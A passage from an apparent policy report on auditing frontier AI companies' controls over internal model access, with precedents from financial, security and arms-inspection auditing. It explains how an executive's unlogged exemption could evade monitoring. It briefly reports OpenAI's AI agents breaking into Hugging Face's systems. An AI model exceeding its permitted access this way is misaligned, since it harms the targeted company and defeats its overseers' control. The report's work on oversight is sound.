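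None of these arrangements makes a covert test a good way to find a standing exemption. The exemption at the invented company belongs to one named account. If the auditor tests a new account with the same job title and permissions, the software will log its activity normally and the test will miss the exemption. The test has to use the executive's own account, which is hard to do without the executive knowing.

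The auditor can rely on surprise instead of deceiving the executive. The auditor arrives at the executive's office and asks the executive to open a session with the helpful-only model immediately. The software should block the session, because the executive is not among the 40 cleared people, and log the attempt. If the session opens, or the attempt isn't in the log, the auditor has found the exemption. If the executive refuses to take part or asks for an hour to prepare, the auditor can report that. An unannounced inspection like this is better than a covert test for finding an exemption. A covert test is better for finding out whether an administrator would obey an order to switch off the log, as long as at least one senior person is willing to give the order.

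Control over the results matters as much as control over the test. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, told a House committee that his reviews were possible only because his auditors had "unfettered access" to information. He said that letting those under audit decide what to disclose is an inherent conflict of interest. His office's position has since proved less secure than his testimony suggests.

In 2025 his successor, Joseph Cuffari, ran covert tests that raised concerns about a popular new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, a key finding was classified Top Secret, and the department allowed only 13 people, named by Secretary Kristi Noem, to see it. None of the TSA's leaders was among them, so the auditors could not discuss the finding with the agency that had to fix the problem. Noem testified that all the recommendations had been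 carried out, but Cuffari wrote in March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this.

DHS and TSA spokespeople called the report misleading and cited more than 1,000 tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Outsiders can't judge who was right about shoe screening. But Noem, the head of the department, had restricted who could read the finding, and Duckworth (2026), a US senator, wrote that Noem's office had also repeatedly reminded the inspector general of a power to stop his audits that had never been used.

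An AI company's chief executive could do much the same by declaring a test result too sensitive to share. The auditor's contract should therefore name the people who will receive the results before the first test, including at least one whom the executives can't remove.

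## Confidentiality objections, cleared auditors and secure reading rooms

A chief executive who wants to keep something from an auditor can usually give a respectable reason, because AI companies hold a lot of information that outsiders could misuse. Most arrangements that protect this information also limit the evidence available to the auditor.

### Trade secrets and model weights

An auditor could leak information that the company can never make secret again. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Training methods are valuable too, because a competitor who learns them can use them without copying a file.

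Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the LLaMA case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They identify seven security risks of letting outsiders test a model, and rate how much each type of access adds to them. They consider access that lets testers change a model's internals the most dangerous. The ratings are only indicative, and Google supported the project.

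An access auditor needs permission lists, settings, logs and counts of requests, but not a copy of the weights or the ability to change a model. The auditor can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the inventory while the company's staff handle the file. The objection about exposing weights is therefore weaker for access audits than for many tests of models. The trade-secret objection is stronger, because the access software may be stored with research code, and anyone who maps the routes to a model learns how the company organises its work.

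The usual answer to confidentiality objections is a secure reading room, and Charnock and colleagues describe several. In US patent lawsuits, experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers and can't take copies away. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. An AI company could also require auditors to use company laptops and let the company's lawyers check their notes.

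Checking an auditor's laptop and notes can warn the people under examination. If the company manages the laptop, its administrators can see what the auditor searches for. At the invented company, the executive might learn within minutes that the auditor had searched the access software for "exempt", and an engineer could delete the standing exemption within hours. An outside custodian could hold the auditor's notes and search history instead, and open them only if the company has grounds to suspect a leak.

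Read-only access also prevents auditors from running the software. At FTX, the most reliable check would have been to run a copy and see what it did. The reading room therefore needs a working copy of the access-control software as well as its source code.

The auditor's access also has to end. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, and the next auditor can include the previous auditor's account when testing whether people who have left still have access.

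### A guide for dishonest employees

An audit report puts in one document what different people at the company know separately, such as which models have no log, which alerts nobody reads and how long an emergency account stays open. A dishonest employee could learn more from the report than from any single colleague.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone exploit those safeguards. It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and only after showing that they can protect it.

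That is sensible, but somebody has to decide what is necessary. If the invented company decides, it may hand over the approved list of 40 people but withhold the network settings that reveal other routes to the model. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

Vetting the auditors also helps. A company can check their backgrounds itself, or a government can give them security clearance, but whoever does the vetting gains a say in who does the audit. States must consent to each nuclear inspector the IAEA assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets, and such a veto could also keep out the best inspector. Government clearance is a further problem if people fear that a head of state might misuse the company's models, because that person's officials would be choosing the auditors.

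Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to the company's board and executives. That makes sense for most findings, since the company has to fix the problems. But if the audit covers executives, they would learn from the full report which routes the auditor never checked. The sections that identify those routes should go only to directors and officials whom the audit did not examine.

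Confidentiality is a strong reason to withhold an audit's technical details, but a weak reason to withhold its conclusions. Publishing the finding that "the log omitted one account, and the company has corrected this" would not help anyone break in. The administrators and security staff who could do the most harm also know many of the blind spots already.

### Private data in the logs

An employee's session with an internal model may contain a customer's medical question or a colleague's performance review. The people concerned never agreed to let an auditor read it, and the company may have promised to keep it private.

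Researchers who use health records face the same confidentiality problem. They often work in trusted research environments, controlled systems where staff check every result before it leaves. An AI company could set up a similar system for auditors, replace people's names with codes and remove the text of each session. To test whether every session ran under a cleared account, the auditor needs only each session's account, model and time.

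Suppose the invented company gives the auditor its sign-in records in this form. If each person has a different code, the auditor will count 41 codes against 40 approved names. But if the company assigns the codes, it can give the executive the same code as a busy researcher, and the auditor will count only 40. The auditor or the identity provider should therefore assign the codes.

Removing the text weakens the audit more, because the auditor can no longer tell whether a session labelled "vaccine research" had anything to do with vaccines. As a compromise, the auditor could choose a small sample to read in full, with customers' names removed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would have to choose the AI system and write its instructions, then plant some sessions with known problems and check whether those problems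 appear in the summaries.

### Auditors who work for several companies

Few people can audit a frontier AI company, so the same auditors will probably work for several competitors. Even if they promise not to disclose one client's methods to another, they will remember what they have seen. An auditor who knows how one company fixed a difficult training problem could reveal the fix to another just by asking a pointed question.

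Companies planning a merger have a similar difficulty because they remain competitors until the deal closes. They often give prices and customer lists to a clean team, a small group that works in an isolated room or data store and shares only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which a few team members see the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

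The rest of the team then has to rely on those few. This is risky if the partner who signs the opinion is not among them, because nobody senior has reviewed the most important evidence. Strict separation between clients also prevents auditors from using what they learned at one company when they audit the next. An auditor who has found unmonitored contractors at one client will want to look for them at others. The audit firm could pass on the check for unmonitored contractors without naming the client that prompted it, though with so few clients the staff might guess.

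The objection also applies to the company's own researchers, who may be free to join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors could pose less risk than these researchers if the auditors are under strong enough restrictions, including a cooling-off period before working for a competitor.

### Findings in court

When an auditor finds a weakness, the company has a dated record that it knew about the problem, while a competitor that has not been audited has no such record. Charnock and colleagues accept that voluntary assessments could therefore expose well-intentioned companies to lawsuits while shielding those that refuse.

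Objectors cite the case of Capital One, an American bank that suffered a data breach. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. The judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit, so the usual protection for documents prepared for litigation did not apply. An attestation would be even harder to protect, because its purpose is to inform outsiders.

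A non-disclosure agreement won't stop a court from ordering an auditor to disclose confidential information. But it can require the auditor to tell the company about the order, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive papers confidential.

Lawyers may also want the auditor to write less down or deliver findings orally. That would seriously weaken an attestation, because the auditor needs records to support the opinion and others need them to check the work later. It would be better to have a law that kept audit papers out of private lawsuits if the company gave them to a regulator. Without one, companies have to accept some of this risk, because an audit that could never produce an embarrassing document wouldn't reassure many people.

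### The Huawei centre

The closest precedent for a cleared team on a company's own premises is the Cyber Security Evaluation Centre that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. Huawei opened it under an agreement with the British government, which was concerned about Huawei equipment in the country's phone networks. The centre's staff examined Huawei's products and source code, although Huawei owned the centre.

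The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) states that the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, including people who had accepted offers but not yet started. All of them needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Clearance typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. The requirement ruled out a significant number of applicants, and one person who had already started failed the vetting and had to leave. The British government and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve the building, which could hold all of Huawei's source code. In 2018 the staff completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of larger systems.

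The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. It reported only one minor problem, which was with getting information and equipment delivered on time.

The centre was critical of Huawei even though Huawei owned it. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security in 2019. Huawei had made no material progress on the problems from the year before. The board could give "only limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable, a phrase it used as a warning and not in the accounting sense of a review. All the board's members, including the Huawei executive, agreed to the report. The next annual report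 reached a similar conclusion, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

However, the staff could not reliably confirm that the source code they read was the code Huawei had used to build the software running in British networks, because its build process was too disorderly. An auditor in an AI company's reading room would have the same problem if the company could not show that the access software on the screen was the version in use.

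Skadden also notes that the board did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, which is a much stronger claim than the board made. The board found many ordinary faults and no sign that anyone planted them, but someone could still have hidden a backdoor among them.

The centre is good evidence that a cleared team can work inside a company, read its most sensitive code and still support severe published findings. It is weaker evidence about controls on executives, because its staff examined Huawei's products and not what managers could order people to do. The findings mattered partly because the government could restrict Huawei's business in Britain, a pressure that an AI company hosting auditors voluntarily does not face.

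### TikTok and chemical-weapons inspections

TikTok offered the US government a similar arrangement. Officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw, since TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Under TikTok's proposal, the American software company Oracle would store US users' data, inspect the source code at a secure site and then build the app from that code. Building the app addresses the difficulty at Banbury, because Oracle would know which code went into it.

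The government rejected TikTok's proposal. In 2024 it told a federal appeals court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Reviewers would have to get through about 1.8 million lines a day while engineers kept changing the code. TikTok argued that the government had not engaged seriously with its offer, but the court deferred to the government's judgement that the safeguards were not enough. An AI company's access software is far smaller than TikTok's whole codebase, so an auditor could plausibly review all of it. The auditor should then watch the company build and install the reviewed version.

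Arms inspectors use a method called managed access to examine sites that legitimately contain secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It may let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. But if the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation.

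This duty would be particularly useful at an AI company. The invented company could refuse to show an auditor the text of a session, but it would then have to provide evidence another way, such as by letting a cleared member of the audit team read the text. Refusing without offering an alternative would count against the company. However, managed access has had little testing in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first 25 years.

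### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the people who run the machine. The auditor and the company agree on a program, and hardware attestation lets each check that the enclave has loaded it. Both then enter their private data, and the enclave releases only the agreed result.

At the invented company, the program could compare the session log with the approved list and report how many sessions came from uncleared accounts. The auditor wouldn't see any private text. The auditor could also enter the details of 30 covert test requests and learn how many appeared in the log, without revealing to the company which requests were tests.

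OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing private data, has run small pilots of enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The aim was to evaluate a model while keeping both the model and the test questions private. The pilots make it more plausible that a company would accept such a system, but they didn't test staff access at a large company.

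An enclave can check only the log the company puts in, so it would miss the executive's unlogged sessions. It also runs only the programs the parties agreed on beforehand. If a program finds three sessions from uncleared accounts, the auditor will want to know whose accounts they were, but the company may refuse to run another program to find out. The agreement should therefore let the auditor see the full record whenever a program finds a violation.

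### Publishing a result without the details

Accountants already write some reports for a limited audience. A SOC 2 report normally has a paragraph restricting its use to the company, its customers and others who know enough to understand it. An auditor who found the standing exemption at the invented company could prepare three versions:

| Version | Readers | What it could include |
|---|---|---|
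| Public summary | Anyone | One uncleared account could use a helpful-only model without leaving a log entry, from March to September |
| Restricted-use report | Government customers, major investors | The tests, the sample sizes, the control that failed and how the company fixed it |
| Confidential annex | The regulator and independent directors | The account's owner, the line of code and any routes the auditor could not test |

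The public summary should mention that a confidential annex exists. The Huawei board had no such annex in 2019, and it told readers that it had not needed one and that the published report was its full assessment. The public therefore had the board's word that it had not kept worse findings for officials.

Companies also need the right to redact some details, and the terms of that right matter. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators did explain how significant the redactions were. In a METR report on several companies, editors removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

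Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower terms, under which a company could redact information that is commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. It matters who decides what to redact, because a finding that an executive has a standing exemption from access controls is both unfavourable and security-sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

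An attestation should require that statement. A redaction is material if a reader who saw the missing text might reach a different conclusion. At the invented company, the auditor could remove the executive's name and the line of code from the public summary, because the reader would still know that a control had failed. Removing the fact that the account belonged to an executive would be material, because readers would probably assume the failure involved an ordinary employee. If the company insisted on removing that fact, the auditor would have to say that the summary omitted something important about who had escaped the control.

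### What a bare pass is worth

If a company announces only that it "passed an independent audit of its internal access controls", readers don't know which models the audit covered, whether it tested executives' accounts, how much the auditor could see, or whether the company had the right to block a bad report. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would give a company this right, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. A company might accept an audit more readily on those terms, but a published pass would be weaker evidence that its controls work.

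Some invented numbers show how much these details matter. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies have a hidden exemption for an executive, and that auditors always pass companies that don't have one:

| Type of audit | Companies with an exemption that still pass | Share of all passing companies that have an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Finds half of the exemptions | 50 of 100 | 5.3% |
| Finds one in ten | 90 of 100 | 9.1% |
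| Finds half, but the company can hide two failures and hire another auditor each time | About 88 of 100 | 8.9% |

Without any audit, the risk that a company has an exemption would be 10%. A pass from the first kind of audit nearly halves that risk, while a pass from either of the other two barely reduces it. The last row assumes that each new auditor has an independent 50% chance of finding the exemption. A reader who sees only "passed" can't tell which row applies.

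A company's failure to disclose an audit's scope is some evidence that the audit was narrow, since the company would normally advertise a thorough one. It can't easily justify the omission by citing confidentiality, because a dishonest employee gains almost nothing from learning the period covered, the types of account tested, the auditor's level of access or the number of earlier audits the company chose not to publish.

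## Auditor independence, expertise and capture

Readers who know exactly what an audit covered still have to trust the auditor. Suppose an auditor at the invented company reaches the line in the access software that gives the executive a standing exemption. An auditor who values the company as a client might understand the line but leave it out of the report. One without the right training might scroll past it, not realising that it turns off the log. One who has spent years around AI companies might understand it, hear that everybody makes exceptions for demonstrations, and sincerely agree that it isn't worth mentioning. Coming to share a company's outlook in this way is usually called capture.

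Lack of independence, lack of expertise and capture need different remedies. Paying auditors from a neutral fund gives them less reason to keep quiet about what they find, but it doesn't give them the skill to review access-control software. Capture may be the hardest to notice, because a captured auditor can be skilled, financially independent and honest.

### Who chooses and pays

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and decides whether to rehire it. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

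The experiment covered 473 plants. Some, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things together. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants ("back-checks"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

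Under the old arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

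Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy. An AAL-2 audit of a frontier AI company costs $1 million or more, so a fund for five companies might need $5 million a year, which the companies could easily afford. Central payment would also matter more than in Gujarat, because an auditor with two AI clients would lose half of its income from AI audits if one left, whereas a pollution auditor with a dozen clients can survive losing one.

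Random assignment would work less well with so few companies and auditors. If four firms were capable of the work and two had commercial ties to the invented company, the regulator could choose only between the other two, and the company would soon know both well. Even so, random assignment would be better than letting the company pick the more accommodating firm.

Back-checks, in which a second auditor repeats a test, would work for some tests but not others. If the first auditor counts 41 accounts that the access software admits, the second should also count 41, provided that nobody has changed the permissions. But an engineer may answer differently in a second interview, and two careful auditors can disagree about whether a session had a proper research purpose.

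Back-checks also need to carry a penalty. Suppose an auditor omits a finding to keep a client worth $1 million, and a second auditor repeats a random fifth of the tests. The second auditor has a 20% chance of catching the omission, so a purely self-interested auditor would report the finding only if the penalty for omitting it were more than $5 million.

The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI companies, because Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it. An honest report on an AI company's access controls might change very little if nobody had the power to act on it.

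### Prager Metis's indemnity clauses

Prager Metis, the firm that failed to understand FTX, also faced SEC charges over its independence from other clients. *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* (Ho, 2024) reports the SEC's allegation that between December 2017 and October 2020 the firm improperly included indemnity clauses in its contracts for 62 audits, 11 examinations and 144 reviews. Such clauses commit the client to covering certain losses that the auditor might suffer because of the work, such as the cost of a lawsuit, which gives the auditor less reason to be careful.

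The SEC has held since at least 1982 that such clauses impair independence. The 217 engagements involved 62 clients, 54 of them publicly traded, and earned Prager Metis more than $3 million in fees. The firm settled for $1.205 million, at most about 40% of those fees. Some firms may treat the penalty for losing independence as a business expense if it is smaller than the fees.

The case doesn't establish that any of the 217 opinions was wrong, and it can't explain the FTX audits, which began after the period in the complaint. But an auditor of an AI company might well ask for an indemnity, because a firm that earned $1 million for an opinion could face far larger claims if an insider later used a model to cause a disaster. With few competitors, the firm could refuse to work without protection. A cap on the auditor's liability, set by law and the same for every client, would be safer than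 a promise from the company it audits.

### What inspections of auditors find

The PCAOB inspects a selection of each firm's audits, chosen mostly because they look risky. Its most serious common finding is that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or the internal controls when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest US firms:

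| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficiency rate in 2025 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 5% | 14% |
| EY | 64 | 5% | 28% |
| PwC | 64 | 9% | 16% |
| KPMG | 64 | 13% | 20% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 33% | 48% |
| BDO | 29 | 34% | 60% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found an audit deficiency rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that results improved again across a broad range of firms in 2025. Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a rate of 66% for them, down from more than 75%.

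A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong or that the company has an undisclosed material weakness, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on KPMG. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, makes the same point and notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The six firms in the table had 312 inspections between them, and about 39 of the audits were deficient. The single correction is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out errors that nobody found.

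The fall in the Big Four's combined rate, from 20% to 8% in one year, has also attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates the odds of a fall that large by chance at 1 in 14,000 and argues that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

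The argument is speculative, as its author accepts. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, although a generally lenient inspector would produce the same pattern. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* says regulators abroad reported slightly more audits with problems in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51. I can't interpret the trend reliably without the draft findings, which are secret by law.

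An inspector of AI auditors would be vulnerable to the same pressure, and a government that wanted favourable reports on an AI company could weaken the inspector without interfering with the auditor directly.

### Templated SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 reports have their own quality problem, because some firms appear to produce them from a template. The warning about this began with *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a feature published on 1 February 2026 in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, although people often attribute it to the AICPA as a body. The feature quotes members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, whose firms sell these examinations and compete with cheaper firms. One member says that any five reports from such a cheaper firm are identical apart from the client's logo.

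According to the feature, dozens of software vendors now sell tools that automatically collect a client's evidence. These tools can save auditors substantial work. But some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours and send their customers to a network of small accounting firms, which then have to meet those deadlines.

The AICPA responded formally in May with an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a firm's engagements don't conform to professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical. A reviewer who suspects this may compare about five of the firm's engagements, led by different partners. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work before the reviews began.

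The consequences it describes are corrective, such as changes to a firm's quality management or an outside review of finished work. It names no firm that the AICPA has punished. The AICPA can go further and remove a firm from the programme, and its *Peer Review Firm Terminations* (2026) lists the firms removed since 2015. Removal can be serious in states such as California, where accounting firms that do audit work need a peer review every three years to renew their licences, according to the Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report*.

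The best-known allegations in 2026 concerned Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that anonymous former customers claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and that drafts contained auditors' conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. Delve disputed some of the claims, and the matter was unresolved when a law firm discussed it in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*.

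Comparing an audit firm's reports across clients would be a poor safeguard for audits of frontier AI companies. A firm might have only one or two such clients, so a reviewer couldn't find five engagements to compare. It would be better to check whether the tests in the report refer to things that only this company has, such as its helpful-only models and the ways to access them.

### Who could do the work

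No existing profession has all the skills that an audit of internal model access needs.

| Type of auditor | Existing strengths | Likely gaps | Main funding | Sources of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Sampling, documenting evidence, signing opinions | Reading access software; judging how dangerous a session was | Fees from the audited company | Repeat fees, consulting, business partnerships |
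| Security firms | Finding ways round a control; reading configurations | Testing a control over a whole year; reporting to the public | Fees from the audited company | Repeat fees; selling repairs for the faults they find |
| Non-profit evaluators | Understanding models and how researchers use them | Formal tests of controls; enough staff | Donations and grants | Invitations, free computing credits, future jobs |
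| Government institutes | Testing models; handling classified material | Formal tests of controls; a legal right of access | Taxes | Voluntary access, political priorities, future jobs |

Accounting firms have by far the most staff, with hundreds of thousands at each of the Big Four, but very few of those employees could audit a research cluster. Some firms also do business with AI companies. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give its staff Anthropic's Claude. A firm that resells an AI company's product has a financial interest in that company's reputation.

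Security firms are probably the most likely to find the invented company's exemption, because they routinely look for ways round controls. Security and accounting firms overlap. Schellman, which employs one of the critics of templated reports, specialises in both compliance and cybersecurity.

METR is small, but its staff understand frontier models. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. Those are worth money, and a company can decline to renew them. An evaluator's staff may also hope to work at an AI company, where the pay is usually much higher. That gives them a reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies, though it doesn't make them dishonest, and a reputation for finding problems may help them get hired.

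The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded to promote audits of frontier AI, illustrates how closely connected the field is. It doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no donor provides most of the money, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, is working with the AICPA on a certification for AI systems, which the Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027. None of these ties is secret or improper, but few experts have no connection to the industry.

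Government institutes don't depend on fees. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It has tested unreleased models by agreement with the companies, which could be less willing to give access to an institute that published embarrassing findings about their executives. An institute also answers to a government whose leader might want to misuse the models.

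Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills should subcontract or form consortia. An accounting firm could run the examination and sign the opinion, a security firm could look for ways to reach the model, and a non-profit evaluator could judge which sessions were dangerous. The signing partner would have to understand the others' work well enough to challenge it, or they would be in much the same position as FTX's auditor.

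### Remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | Difficulty with few companies and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Readers can discount a friendly opinion | Nearly every expert has ties, so readers can't choose an auditor without them |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less hope of a job with the client | The people excluded may be the most capable |
| Rotation | A new auditor questions what the last one accepted | There may be nobody to rotate to, and each new auditor starts by learning the systems |
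| Pooled or levy funding | The company can't threaten to withhold the fee | Whoever controls the fund gains that power |
| Assignment by a third party | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Each company may have only one or two eligible auditors |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't sign opinions | The first examiners have to come from the same small group |
| An inspector of auditors | Somebody checks the evidence behind an opinion | The inspector needs scarce experts too |
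| Liability | Careless or dishonest opinions cost money | Large risks may drive away the few who can do the work |

Disclosure takes little effort and is worth requiring, but it is a weak safeguard on its own. A reader who learns that the auditor accepts computing credits from the company still doesn't know whether the auditor omitted anything. Disclosure should cover contract terms as well as money. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns accountants that an arrangement with a software vendor can threaten their independence if it limits their ability to set the scope and timing of their work, obtain evidence or communicate deficiencies. The same test would be useful for auditors' contracts with an AI company, including the terms attached to free access.

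US financial auditing already uses cooling-off periods and rotation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year, and the lead partner must step aside after five years. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who leave an AI company also wait before auditing. Rotation is one of the few remedies aimed directly at capture. The company must justify existing exceptions to each new partner, such as an executive's account that bypasses the log, even if it discussed them with the previous one.

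Pooled funding can cover computing credits as well as fees. Companies could give credits to a common fund, which would distribute them without telling the companies who received what. However, a compulsory levy does not fully protect a body's budget. Public companies and brokers must pay fees to fund the PCAOB, so no audit firm can cut off its money, but the SEC approves its budget and has reduced it.

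Accrediting auditors requires a standard to test them against. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include AVERI, has published a first standard for outside evaluations. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" that needs a more demanding successor. A state registry of auditors would be a start, but a listing would be evidence of competence only if someone had examined the applicant.

Brundage also proposes a "PCAOB-for-AI", which could pay better than government does and have the power to impose fines or withdraw accreditation. The PCAOB can inspect only a fraction of public-company audits, but the AI market is small enough that an inspector of AI auditors could examine every audit of five companies each year and repeat some of the tests. The existing PCAOB is unlikely to take on the job soon because its legal remit is still the audits of public companies and brokers, although it created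 a Super Intelligence Unit within its enforcement division in November 2026 (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

### Strict independence and scarce expertise

Rules that make auditors more independent also exclude people who understand the company. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people in the world could competently audit a frontier AI company's internal access, and five companies each need a team of four. Thirty-five of those people have worked for one of the five companies in the past two years, and another 10 work for organisations that accept credits directly from these companies. A rule that excludes both groups leaves 15 people to fill 20 places.

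Dropping the rule on credits would fill the places. Routing the credits through a common fund would also fill them, bringing the number back to 25, while keeping most of the auditors' independence. Allowing former employees to audit any company they never worked for would add many of the other 35, and these auditors would know where exemptions tend to be found.

The rules should therefore be strictest where they exclude the fewest experts. No auditor should hold shares in the client, accept an indemnity from it, or let it decide whether to publish the opinion. The partner who signs the opinion should not have recently been employed by any of the AI companies, and should agree not to take a job with one for some years afterwards. Specialists on the team could have closer ties to the companies if the report discloses those ties and someone without them reviews the specialists' work.

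Training more auditors would ease the shortage, but it takes time, and AI companies will try to hire the best of them. Until then, a regulator may have to choose between an expert who once worked with an executive at the audited company and an auditor who has no such ties but can't understand the access-control software. The expert is usually the better choice for finding exemptions from the access controls, provided that someone else decides whether they go in the report.

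## What laws, voluntary commitments and embedded assessments now provide

No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires an AI company to hire an auditor for its internal access controls. Several laws, a White House agreement and some company promises cover closely related matters, and outside evaluators have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This section examines whether each of these would lead anyone to check the controls on human insiders, including the company's leaders.

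### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company manages such risks from internal use of its models. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from tampering or copying by "internal or external parties", so the law covers insider threats. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

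SB 53 doesn't require outside verification. Delaney and colleagues point out that it sets no minimum standard for a company's framework. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but a company could probably satisfy this by writing that it seldom uses them. The law also treats a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An executive's use of a model to read a competitor's email would fall far below that threshold.

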